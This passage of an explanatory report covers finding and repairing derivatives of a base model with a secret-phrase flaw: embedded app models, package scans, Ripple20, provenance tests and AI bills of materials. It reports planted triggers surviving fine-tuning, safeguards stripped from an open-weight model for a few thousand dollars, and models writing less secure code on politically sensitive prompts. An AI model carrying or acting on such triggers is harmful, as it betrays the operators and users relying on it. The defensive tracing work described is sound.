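With that control, the hospital's engineer can test the phrase on DischargeWriter the day the researcher publishes it. If the flaw is there, the engineer can block the phrase before it reaches the model, train the model to refuse it, or switch to another model until there is a better fix. The insurer can also test the phrase, but it can't change the weights and has to accept whatever the developer decides about repair or shutdown. If B's developer went bankrupt, the hospital would be in a much stronger position than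 the insurer.

There is some evidence that operators can make such changes quickly and cheaply. DoorDash estimated that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, though one would take up to six months. This supports the reply, but the company had good reason to sound flexible in front of the committees. A less welcome example is the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report says that the model's refusal rate for harmful requests was cut from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

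That example shows that people outside the developer can change a model's safety behaviour for a few thousand dollars, but not that they can repair it as easily. Someone removing safeguards succeeds if most harmful requests go through. The hospital has to stop the phrase from working in every form, including misspellings and translations that nobody has tried, and make sure the letters are still accurate afterwards.

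The reply also holds only if operators know what to test. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Operators can check for this by giving a model the same programming task with and without such a topic and comparing the results. But operators who haven't read about the finding are unlikely to try this, because ordinary tests of coding models don't mention politics.

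The supporters are right about what a capable operator can do after a warning, and for some organisations that may matter more than being on a list. Airbnb and DoorDash have engineers who follow news about the models they use. But the partner clinic has a program that writes letters, and nobody there would connect it with a headline about B.

### Warning people whose names nobody has

Since no one can write to all of B's private operators, the developer has to warn them in public. Besides the model's name, it would help to publish checksums of the affected files and a list of the best-known compressed versions. The checksums would let an engineer identify an unchanged copy in a folder called clinical-base-02, and the list would alert people who never visited B's original page. DischargeWriter has different weights, so its checksum would not match, and the hospital would need its own notes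 or a test to run instead.

The most useful test is the phrase, but publishing it also gives it to attackers. The developer of a closed model can avoid this by correcting the model, or switching off the affected fine-tunes, before disclosing the flaw. B's developer cannot give the hospital a head start on attackers. It could keep the phrase secret and offer to share it with operators who come forward, but attackers might pose as operators, and operators who missed the announcement would still be running the old model when the phrase leaked.

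If the hospital does see the warning, the rest is up to it. It can stop DischargeWriter within minutes and go back to writing letters by hand. To repair DischargeWriter properly, the hospital would have to repeat the training on the corrected B, which it can do only if it has kept the discharge notes, and it would then have to remember the clinic.

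## Models embedded in apps, devices and installed software

The note-taking app in the table runs a compressed copy of B on the user's phone. This copy is an embedded model, which means its weights are stored inside an app, a device or installed software. The hospital and its partners have a handful of copies of DischargeWriter, but the app's maker may have put B on a million phones, whose owners probably think of the model as a feature of the app.

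Many products with AI features contain no model. Trip Helper sends its questions to an inference provider, and the teddy bear Kumma relied on OpenAI's models. If a provider corrects a remote model, every product that calls it gets the correction, whereas an embedded model stays the same until somebody replaces the file. Trying the feature with the internet connection off will often show which kind a product uses, though some products use both. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found 1,468 Android apps with models on the device and 1,341 that called remote models; 182 apps did both.

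### Who can replace the weights

| Where the model is | Example | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or browser | Google's Gemini Nano, Apple's on-device model | Google or Apple |
| A single app | The note-taking app's copy of B | The app's maker, through an update or a new download |
| Firmware (a device's built-in software), or a machine with no network connection | A factory camera that checks for faulty parts | The device's maker and owner together, perhaps by visiting the machine |

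On Android, apps can share one copy of Gemini Nano. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* page, a system service called AICore distributes and updates the model, so app makers don't have to.

Google's Chrome browser also uses Gemini Nano. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the computer's graphics hardware and then downloads a larger or smaller version of the model, or none if the computer is too weak. Each time it starts, Chrome checks for a new version, downloads it in the background and switches to it without interrupting the user. Chrome also deletes the model if the disk is nearly full or a company's administrator has disabled the feature.

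Google can replace a flawed Gemini Nano without knowing who owns the devices or which apps use the model. The owners may not know they have it. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* describes reports that Chrome was quietly using up to 4 GB for the model. Google replied that desktop Chrome had been downloading such models since 2024. But the weights are on other people's hardware, so Google can be less sure that nobody has copied them than the operator of a closed fine-tuning service can be.

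The version of Gemini Nano varies by device. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), a case study of putting language models into a phone game, lists the versions in Google's documentation as of May. Pixel 9 phones and the Galaxy Z Fold7 had the second version, and Pixel 10 phones and the Galaxy S26 had the third. An Android app can check which version a phone has, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. A website can't get the version from Chrome, but the user can find it on one of the browser's internal pages.

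It can be harder to tell whether a system model inherits a flaw from another model. In April, 9to5Google (2026) reported that code written for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, would also work on phones with the upcoming Gemini Nano 4. This suggests that the two models are closely related, but the same code can work with models that don't share weights. Someone who found a flaw in Gemma 4 would have to ask Google whether Gemini Nano 4 has it too, or test Gemini Nano 4 on a phone.

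### Adapters tied to one version

A hospital could train an adapter for a base model called clinical-base-02 and later forget which model that name referred to. Apple's adapter system made this kind of mistake much less likely.

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes how developers could customize the company's on-device model. They downloaded a toolkit containing the files of one version of the model, trained an adapter on their own examples and exported it as a package of about 160 MB. They could test the adapter freely but needed Apple's permission to use it in a published app. Each new version of the model required another adapter.

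In August 2025, a developer on the Apple Developer Forums described an adapter that contained a signature for its base model. The system would not load the adapter if the signature didn't match the model on the device.

If Apple had found a flaw in one version of its model, the signature would have shown which adapters ran on the flawed weights, though each adapter would still have needed testing for the flaw. Apple would also have had a list of developers to warn, from the permissions it had granted. This would not quite have been a list of adapters, because Apple told developers to keep the adapter files on a server and let each phone download the one it needed.

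Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems, according to a June 2026 reply, evidently from Apple's staff, in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*. A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, recommended Core AI, Apple's new framework for running models that developers choose themselves. Some developers may therefore turn to open-weight models, as some of OpenAI's fine-tuning customers may.

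Google itself trains adapters for Gemini Nano. *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) explains that Google tests each version of the model on features such as summarising and proofreading, and trains an adapter for a feature if the results show that it needs one. In Chrome, every new version of the base model needs new adapters. Google could list all of these derivatives from its own records.

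### Reuse in older apps

App makers can also choose their own models, including ones Google has published, and are then responsible for updating them. Two studies from before language models became common in apps show how often apps used the same models.

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They found the same liveness model, which checks that a real person and not a photograph is in front of the camera, in 81 of the apps. The file was encrypted, but its checksum was the same in each app. Only 22% of the encrypted models they found were in a single app.

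Many app makers had presumably bought these models from specialist suppliers such as the Chinese company SenseTime, so a supplier could warn its customers about a flaw. But the researchers also found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one that 12 companies shared, and they suspected that many of these uses were illegal. A supplier that warned only its paying customers would miss companies that used its models illegally.

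In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) looked for models that app makers had adapted from public ones. They searched 62,822 Google Play apps in categories related to images and extracted 267 models from 101 of them. Of these models, 182 were identical copies that came with a Google toolkit. They compared the other 85 with the 91 public models then offered on Google's TensorFlow Hub site.

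To compare two models, they listed each one's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and found the longest series of layers that appeared in both in the same order. The score is twice the number of matching layers divided by the total number of layers in both models. If an app's model has 70 layers, a public one has 66, and 60 match, the score is 2 × 60 ÷ 136, or 88%.

The paper gives two figures for the share of the 85 models that were over 80% similar to public ones. Its introduction and conclusion give 61.18%, but its detailed results count 43 models, or 50.59%. The higher figure corresponds to 52 models, which is also the number that closely resembled another model in the sample, excluding identical copies. The higher figure may come from mixing up the two comparisons, and the lower one seems safer.

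Models of the same design can have unrelated weights, so that figure doesn't show that half of the models were derivatives. Huang and colleagues also compared the weights layer by layer, and 6 of the 43 models were more than 95% similar by this measure. One model for identifying skin cancers was Google's MobileNetV2 with a single layer added at the end. If MobileNetV2 had a flaw, users of that app would have had good reason to want to know, but the app might not have mentioned MobileNetV2.

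### Language models in apps

The models in those two studies mostly recognised faces, objects and printed text. Language models are far larger, and at first few apps included them. Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025), in *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, read the code of 149 open-source Android apps that used a language model:

| Where the language model ran | Apps |
|---|---|
| On an outside company's servers, through its API | 132 |
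| On an outside company's website, shown inside the app | 6 |
| On a server run by the app's developer or user | 5 |
| On the phone | 2 |
| In more than one of these places | 4 |

Two of the four mixed apps could also run a model on the phone, bringing the total to four of the 149 apps. The sample came from GitHub, and 101 of the apps had only one contributor, so it is weak evidence about large commercial apps. It also predates some tools that make embedding a model much easier.

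Oliveira's case study shows that, by April 2026, a single developer could add language models to a phone game in five days. Oliveira added them to Palabrita, a word-guessing game, where they write hints about the hidden word. Phones with at least 8 GB of memory can run Google's Gemma 4 E2B (about 2.6 GB), and phones with at least 2 GB can run Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B (614 MB).

So one game can contain derivatives of two unrelated base models, and an investigator who tried it on a cheap phone would find only Qwen. During Palabrita's development, Oliveira replaced an earlier Gemma model with Qwen in less than eight hours, because the software that runs the models needed only a change of settings. A list of apps that contain a flawed model would therefore have to include the version of each app and, for some apps, the type of phone.

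### Searching app packages for a known model

An app package is a compressed folder, and anyone who has it can open it and look for model files. A search for B, based on the methods in the two older studies, would go like this:

1. Unpack the app and search its program files for the names of software that runs models.
2. Pick out files that could be models. Sun and colleagues looked at file endings and folder names, and ignored files under 8 KB.
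3. Calculate each file's checksum and compare it with the checksums of B and its best-known compressed versions.
4. If nothing matches, compare the layers and weights with B's.

The first two steps already miss some apps. In a test on 219 apps known to contain models, the tool missed 30 because they used software not in its dictionary. The team also checked 100 such apps by hand and found that 24 had model files whose names followed no clear convention.

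An app store is better placed than a researcher to run this search. It already has the package of every app it distributes, can check each new version as it arrives, and can contact the developer through their account. It could also search quietly before the flaw became public.

#### Encryption

Encrypting a model file makes its layers unreadable and changes its checksum, so it no longer matches B's. In 2020, 59% of the apps with on-device models encrypted them, but only 26% did on Google Play. The researchers identified encrypted files by measuring how random their contents looked.

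The liveness model shows that encryption doesn't always hide reuse. If the maker of one app confirms that an encrypted file contains B, a search can find every other app with the same encrypted file. This works when a supplier encrypts a model once and sells that file to many customers, but not when each app maker uses a different key, as the makers of two unrelated note-taking apps presumably would.

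#### Conversion to another format

Converting a model saves its weights, sometimes slightly rounded, in a format for particular software, which again changes the checksum. Palabrita's models are in a Google format for running language models on devices. In *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI*, a session from Apple's 2026 developer conference, an engineer converts Qwen 0.6B into Apple's format and then partly compiles models for particular types of device. Each phone finishes compiling its version after downloading it, so the file that finally runs may be different again.

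Apple also publishes conversion instructions for popular models. A searcher could follow them for B and add the checksums of the resulting files to the list. This would find only apps whose makers used the same instructions and settings. To find the others, the searcher would need software that can read the format and compare the weights directly.

#### Download after installation

Sometimes the package doesn't contain the model. The Apple engineer found that bundling two models would add more than 1 GB to an app, even for people who never used the feature, and decided that the app should download them only when a user asked. One of the apps that Hau and colleagues examined downloaded a language model of the GPT4All family from its publisher's website in the same way.

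In 2020, Sun's team found 109 apps that contained software for running models but no model, and concluded that these apps must download one later. The total number of apps that downloaded models was probably higher, since an app could include one model and download another. Downloading has become much more attractive now that language models take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

To see such a model, a researcher has to install the app on a suitable phone, turn on the right feature and find the file. Sun's team considered this impractical for tens of thousands of apps. An app store might find the model more easily if it also hosts the downloads, as Apple offers to do. If the app's developer uses its own server, the store has to find the model the same way the researcher does, and the developer can switch to another model without submitting a new version of the app.

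A match is therefore good evidence that an app contains B, but an app without a match may still contain it. These searches also don't cover the factory camera, whose firmware may never have been in any app store.

### Ripple20

The factory camera's maker might not know that the camera uses B. It may have bought a finished image-recognition module from a supplier that got the model from someone else. Ordinary software has had this problem for much longer. Ripple20, a group of 19 flaws in networking code, is a well-documented example.

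The code came from Treck, a small American company, and had spread over about twenty years into products such as printers, medical pumps and industrial controllers. JSOF, an Israeli security company, announced the flaws in June 2020 and estimated that they affected hundreds of millions of devices. The most serious could let an attacker take control of a device over a network.

Treck could contact its direct customers, but some of them had built the code into components sold to other manufacturers. A Japanese company had also worked on the code with Treck in the 1990s and later sold its own version under another name. JSOF and national coordination centres, including those in the United States and Japan, had to help trace manufacturers further down the chain. The affected companies included HP, Intel, Schneider Electric, Rockwell Automation, Caterpillar and the medical equipment maker Baxter.

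Security researchers often give manufacturers 90 days before publishing a flaw. JSOF extended this to more than 120 days because some companies asked for more time, partly due to the pandemic. The list was still incomplete at the time of the announcement, and manufacturers kept issuing notices about their products for months afterward.

B would be harder to find than Treck's code in two ways. Treck sold its code, so it had at least an initial list of customers, which B's developer lacks. Investigators could also recognise some devices running Treck's code by how those devices answered network messages, but the factory camera might send only a signal to reject a part.

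However, a flawed model is easier to avoid using than flawed networking code. An owner may be able to turn off the camera's automatic inspection and have people check the parts, but a network printer is of little use without its network connection.

### Why known copies stay unrepaired

Treck had corrected its code by the time JSOF announced the flaws, but a pump already in a hospital still had them until its maker built the correction into new firmware and the hospital installed it. The maker of an old product might no longer exist or might have stopped issuing updates.

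Repairing the note-taking app is easier but still takes several steps. B's developer has to release a corrected model. The app's maker then has to compress it, check that it still works well on ordinary phones and publish it as an update, which each user's phone has to install. If the app downloads its model separately, updating the app might leave the old weights in place, so the maker also has to make sure the app fetches the new file and stops using the old one.

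The makers of such apps may not regularly check the model. Hau and colleagues measured how often new releases changed the code that deals with the language model. Among apps that called an outside API and had published at least one release, typically 66.7% of releases changed that code. For the two apps that ran a model only on the phone, the median was 7.1%. Two apps are too few for a firm conclusion, and the figure counts changes to code, not to weights. Still, the result fits the researchers' suggestion that a local model needs less attention once it works. A maker who has not touched the model for two years may not notice a warning about it.

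Embedded models are attractive because they keep users' data private, but that privacy also hides any misuse. If users' notes never leave their phones, the app's maker can't search past prompts for the secret phrase, as a cloud company that keeps prompts might. The app's maker also can't tell whether the flaw has harmed anyone, so the repair is easier to put off.

Google and Apple can replace a system model without going through app makers, but the replacement may not reach every device. If the second version of Gemini Nano had a flaw, releasing a fourth version for new phones would not help Pixel 9 owners. Google would also have to correct the second version or give the Pixel 9 a newer model it could run. Apple has delivered new models with operating-system updates, so people who put off the update keep the old model.

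A new model can also break apps that worked with the old one. When Apple changed its model in version 26.4 of its operating systems, it told developers to retest their prompts. An app maker with its own copy of B can avoid that work by keeping the old model until someone complains.

Makers can prepare for this by designing apps that work without the model. Oliveira's game has ready-made hints, such as the number of letters in the word, for when the model fails. If Qwen3 had a dangerous flaw, Oliveira could release a version that used only these hints and restore the model later. The note-taking app could drop its AI features and still take notes.

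But people would still have to install the new version of either app. Removing the note-taking app from a store would stop new downloads but normally leave existing copies in place. Someone who wants a model that ignores its safety training could turn off updates and keep the flawed B for as long as the phone works.

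## Identifying an undeclared base model from its weights or its answers

An investigator who searches app packages or queries endpoints may find a suspect, such as a model file or a hosted model, with no record of its base model. An origin test compares the suspect with B to find out whether it derives from B.

An origin test does not show whether the suspect has B's flaw. Later training may have removed the flaw from a model that descends from B, and an unrelated model can have the same flaw if its developer used the same tainted training data. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, cite experiments in which planted triggers survived several kinds of further training, but they add that this doesn't show that every trait survives. An investigator who knows the secret phrase can test for the flaw by sending it to the suspect. An origin test is more useful when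 nobody knows the phrase, or when a safe answer might only mean that a filter caught the phrase before it reached the model.

Origin tests also can't discover models, because they require a weights file or an endpoint to query. An investigator can use them only to confirm or weaken a suspicion about a model they can already reach. An outsider can't get the file or query the endpoint for DischargeWriter, which is on the hospital's internal network.

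### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little from where it started, so a child's weights still resemble its parent's. A simple comparison goes like this:

1. Convert both models to the same number format, turning compressed weights back into ordinary numbers.
2. Pair the layers that have the same position and size.
3. Write out each layer's weights as a list and calculate how similar the two lists are.
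4. Average the results over all layers, and compare that average with the scores of models known to be unrelated.

A common measure for the third step is cosine similarity. It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

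Suppose a layer has only four weights:

| Model | Weights in the layer | Sum of products with B | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4, −2, 1, 2 | 25 | 25 ÷ (5 × 5) = 1 |
| A fine-tune of B | 4, −2, 2, 1 | 16 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 24 | 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| An unrelated model | 2, 4, −2, 1 | 8 − 8 − 2 + 2 = 0 | 0 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0 |

The unrelated model's weights are the same size as B's but don't line up with them. With only four weights, two models could easily line up by accident, but real layers can have millions of weights, so in most layers even a modest similarity is hard to explain without a shared origin.

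*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven methods on small models whose ancestry was known because the researchers had trained them. On language models of about 30 million parameters, cosine similarity separated all 21 related pairs from all 24 unrelated ones. Three of the unrelated pairs consisted of a model and another trained to imitate it, which counted as unrelated because no weights had passed between them.

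Larger models from many developers may be harder to identify. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing similarity measures could not even show whether two language models had a common origin. Those measures are more elaborate than the one above. One, for example, compares the spread of the weights in each layer. The paper proposes comparing each layer's singular values instead, which summarise how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. But in *Training Leaves Traces*, comparing singular values worked clearly worse than cosine similarity on the language models. The two papers may calculate the comparison differently, and neither result shows which method an investigator should trust on a model the size of Kimi.

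All these methods need the weights. Simple pairing also breaks down if somebody has removed layers or changed their sizes.

### What Cisco found in NVIDIA's models

Chang and Shah's team, from Cisco and a company called VAIL, tested two methods on models whose parents are public. NVIDIA reports in its documentation that it built some of its Nemotron models from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own base models.

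Cisco's method combines five measurements of the weights into one score. VAIL's method runs each model on the same inputs and fingerprints it from the raw scores it assigns to possible next tokens. Most commercial endpoints return only text, so VAIL's method suits someone who can run the model.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. The list had 15 models when they used Cisco's catalogue of 184, and 100 when they used VAIL's catalogue of 1,159.

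| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share, Cisco | Range | Average Qwen share, VAIL | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 7–33% | 28.1% | 0–54% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 7–33% | 20.4% | 1–38% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0% | 3.9% | 0–18% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | | *14.9%* | |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that the documents predict. If the groups did not differ, an ordering this clear would arise by chance about once or twice in 100,000 tries. So traces of Qwen remained detectable after NVIDIA retrained the models and released them under its own name.

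The ranges show that this reveals little about any single model. By Cisco's measure, a Nemotron model with a 20% Qwen share could be built on either Qwen or NVIDIA's own weights. At least one model built from Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 closest matches by VAIL's measure. When Cisco pooled all 37 of its Nemotron models, the Qwen share was 1.27 times the catalogue's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.56. That interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with no excess.

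The counting method may explain some of these misses. Two Nemotron models built from the same Qwen model should be very similar, so each can appear among the other's neighbours, where it counts as an NVIDIA model and takes a place that a Qwen model might have had. An investigator who suspected a particular model would compare it directly with a particular Qwen model, and this study doesn't measure how often that would work.

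The two methods' results differed most for the models built on NVIDIA's own weights, which VAIL's method found more similar to Qwen than Cisco's did. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, so its models may have learned to behave like Qwen without containing any Qwen weights. Chang and colleagues say they can't tell whether this or differences between the catalogues explains the disagreement. Even so, the possibility is a reason for caution with any test based on behaviour, because a model that matches B may imitate it without being derived from it.

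### Checking that an endpoint serves the advertised model

Someone who can only query an endpoint has to identify its model from the answers. Most tests for this were designed to catch resellers that substitute another model. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a known genuine copy of the model, then measures how much the answers differ. Even genuine copies give slightly different answers each time, so the tester first works out how large a difference chance alone would produce. Testers typically set the threshold so that chance exceeds it only 5% of the time.

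*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether an endpoint runs the model it advertises. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once each and collects 100 answers to each prompt from a local copy of the advertised model. The tester then scores every answer by how predictable its words are according to the local copy, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. If they bunch together, the endpoint differs from the local copy in some way.

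Three methods from 2026 work with less or allow for more:

- **IRIS**, by Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asks for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own habits.
- **Distributional fingerprint auditing**, by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asks five simple questions, such as to pick a letter or a colour, 50 times each. An audit costs less than five cents.
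- **API-TAIL**, by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as a provider's choice of temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

| Test | Requests to the endpoint | What it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
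| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | 4-bit copies in 39–64% of trials, averaged over different rates of substitution | Set at 5% |
| IRIS | 80 | Substitution of 30% of answers, 85% of the time on average | 1.7% |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | 250 | Complete substitution, with over 99.5% of decisions correct for each of four advertised models | Set at 5% |
| API-TAIL | 200 | Substitution of 10% of answers, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

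The detection rates aren't comparable, because the tests involved different tasks. A complete substitution is much easier to notice than a change to one answer in ten. The IRIS figure also excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, which the researchers had identified as too hard to tell apart.

The false alarms are a bigger problem for anyone searching for B. These tests look for any difference from the reference copy, but genuine copies can differ too. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers running the same open-weight model, which its developers attributed to differences in compression and software. Miao's team changed an endpoint's instructions or settings but not its model. After moderate changes, such as a request for lowercase answers, their test flagged DeepSeek Flash at least 99% of the time. Trip Helper, the travel site's assistant, adds the site's instructions to every request, so it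 might fail such a test even if the real B wrote every answer.

API-TAIL deals with this better because its developers set the threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running each model, which made the test stricter about what counts as a substitution. When they held the rank-based test to the same standard, it detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried.

### Why a fine-tune fails these tests

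If the hospital let an investigator run one of these tests on DischargeWriter, the result would probably be "different from B", which is true but doesn't answer the question. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on only 500 examples each, and their test began to detect the change within the first pass through the data. They describe identifying a model's origin as the opposite goal, since a good origin test must be unaffected by fine-tuning.

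There are some hints that related models give similar answers. The pairs that IRIS could not tell apart included closely related models, such as different models in the Qwen3 family. For API-TAIL, the hardest substitute to detect was the advertised model's previous release. In one setting, with long answers from the developer's own platform, the test detected the previous release no more than 7% of the time, even when that release produced a quarter of the answers.

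But failing to tell two models apart is weak evidence that one descends from the other. IRIS also struggled with some models because their answers were not distinctive. Miao's team can also name the most likely substitute from a list of known models. In simulations with 16 models, their method was right 98% of the time with only five answers per question. Their experiments did not include fine-tunes, though, and a method that picks the best match from a list can always name a model, even when the real parent isn't on the list.

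### Testing ancestry from answers

A few researchers have built tests of whether one model derives from another. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) is motivated by a case like B's, in which an organisation learns of a problem in a base model and needs to know which of its other models derive from that base model.

Their test gives the suspect and B the same random snippets of text and counts how often both choose the same next token. Suppose they agree on 450 of 1,000 snippets. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester repeats the comparison with control models known not to be the suspect's ancestors. If the closest control agrees with the suspect on only 300 snippets, the gap is far too big to be chance. The test reports a match only if B agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

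The researchers tried this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 snippets, 90–95% of the test's matches were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true relationships. Choosing snippets on which models tend to disagree cut the number needed to 500. Using more snippets found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the test picked up faint similarities between unrelated models.

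The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random from the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independently built medical models may agree because they do the same job. An investigator testing DischargeWriter would therefore need other medical models as controls. Otherwise, the investigator might mistake shared vocabulary for evidence of a shared base model.

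The next-token test also depends on how the endpoint formats its prompts. A base model continues the text it is given, but a chat service adds formatting around each message before the model receives it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) compared several ancestry and identification tests with and without chat formatting. The next-token test ranked related pairs above unrelated ones almost perfectly when the reference model and the suspects all received plain text, but it did no better than guessing when the reference model received plain text and many of the suspects used chat formatting.

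Their own test, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions instead. It starts with 3,000 general-knowledge questions and keeps 40 for which B gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, and an unrelated model rarely gives that answer. A suspect model that makes the same mistakes is probably a relative. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, compared with 10 for a model from the newer Qwen3 family.

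Stemma sends each question with the options in four different orders, so one test takes 160 requests. Across 770 pairs of models, it had a false-alarm rate of 1% and identified 87.8% of the related pairs, which included fine-tunes, merged models and compressed copies. In a second experiment, which added system prompts, role-play instructions and other changes that a product might make, it identified 93.5% of related pairs. These results are the best evidence so far that answers alone can reveal a fine-tuned descendant behind a product like Trip Helper.

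Results will probably be worse in practice. The 98 related pairs came from only seven groups of models. The 1% rate comes from a threshold fitted to these same pairs, whereas an investigator would have to choose a threshold before knowing which models are related. Stemma also counts models trained to imitate B as relatives, so a match doesn't prove that the suspect contains B's weights. Some products won't answer multiple-choice questions. For example, a tool that only turns notes into letters might rewrite the question as a letter instead of choosing an option.

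B's developer may also be able to test a suspect model using its record of the order of B's training examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes such a test, which relies on language models memorizing their most recent training examples better than earlier ones. If the suspect's text fits the order of B's training better than chance allows, the suspect probably descends from B, because an independently trained model should not show the same pattern. The test can even work on text that the suspect has already published, such as a social media account's posts. Few outsiders could use it, since it requires the training data.

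A determined operator may be able to disguise a model's origin, so a negative result from any of these tests is weaker evidence when the operator has a reason to hide that origin.

### A thousand endpoints

Error rates that look small for one suspect can produce many mistakes in a large search. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 endpoints, 50 of which run derivatives of B. If the test detects 90% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 5% of the other endpoints, it will flag 45 derivatives and about 48 endpoints that are not derivatives.

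| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from B | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not derived from B | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |

The investigator now has about 93 matches, and more than half of them are wrong even though the test is working properly. Unrelated endpoints outnumber derivatives 19 to 1, so the small share of them that match by mistake is larger than the number of derivatives correctly identified. If only five of the 1,000 endpoints ran derivatives, about 50 of the 54 or 55 matches would be false.

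Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the same search would produce about 10 false matches alongside the 45 true ones. Finding all 50 derivatives without lowering the false-alarm rate would still leave 48 false matches. The 90–95% accuracy of reported matches in Nikolić's experiments wouldn't hold in a search like this, because many more of the models tested there had a parent to find (383 of 531 in the larger of the two collections).

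A second test on the 93 matches would remove most of the false matches if the two tests' errors were unrelated, leaving about 40 derivatives and two or three false matches. But two tests that both rely on answers may well have the same errors. An independent medical model that resembles DischargeWriter in one test is likely to resemble it in the next. Where the investigator can get the weights, comparing them is a better second test because it doesn't rely on answers.

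The harm from false matches depends on what people do with them. A private note asking an operator to check whether its model came from B would waste perhaps an hour if the match were false. A false public accusation could do lasting damage, and Stemma's developers say that nobody should use its scores as the only basis for attributing a model or acting against its operator.

Searching from an endpoint to its unknown parent is even harder. An investigator might test the endpoint against 100 possible base models. With a 1% false-alarm rate per test, an endpoint related to none of them would still produce one false match on average. Nikolić's test reduces this problem by first finding the closest candidate and then checking whether it is clearly closer than all the others.

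### Who could run the tests at scale

When an organisation already holds many model files, testing them comes closer to discovering undeclared derivatives. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 MB of a model file, compared with 15 GB for a full model of 7 billion parameters, and checks this sample against a database of known base models. The tool gives a verdict with a probability, or no verdict if the evidence is unclear. It can also estimate how much of each parent went into a merged model, because a model made from 70% of one parent and 30% of another has the same proportions in its sampled weights.

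About 1.35 million models on Hugging Face had no declared parent in August 2025. Sampling all of them at that rate would mean reading 135 to 400 terabytes, which is a lot for a university team but manageable for Hugging Face, which stores the files. An error rate of one false match per thousand files would produce more than a thousand false matches. So far, Bin Adil and Aamir have published an inferred family tree of 55 models.

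An inference provider could run the same comparison on the weights its customers upload, if their contracts allow it. An app store could do the same with the model files it can read.

The operator of a private model is best placed to test its origin. If somebody compressed or retrained B before the hospital got it, a checksum won't identify the model in the folder clinical-base-02, but the hospital's staff can download B and compare the weights. They would still have to test DischargeWriter for the flaw.

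## Inventories and disclosure rules that could reveal hidden derivatives

The hospital's staff would not need to compare weights if the engineer had noted, on the day of the download, that the folder clinical-base-02 held version 1.0 of B. Several governments and security agencies want companies to keep such records. The proposals involve three different kinds:

| Record | Who keeps it | Who can read it |
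|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Each operator, for the models it runs | The operator |
| Supplier's statement | A supplier, who hands it over with the product | The customer |
| Register | A public authority, for many companies at once | The authority, and sometimes the public |

Inventories and suppliers' statements can help even if nobody combines them into a central list. Suppose B's developer publishes a warning that lists the affected versions and their file checksums. The hospital can search its inventory for B, find DischargeWriter and start testing it without the developer needing to know about the hospital. With a supplier's statement, a customer can do the same for a model that somebody else chose, such as the one in the factory camera.

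The developer still can't tell how many operators have checked. Only a register would let someone write to operators who had missed the news, and only to those it lists.

### The G7's elements for an AI bill of materials

A supplier's statement usually takes the form of a bill of materials. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components of a program, much as a food label lists ingredients. An AI bill of materials adds the models and the data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published a set of "minimum elements" for one. It sorted 50 elements into seven clusters:

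| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and format |
| System level properties | 9 | The product as a whole, including its maker, components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the product |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The data used to train and test the models |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the product |
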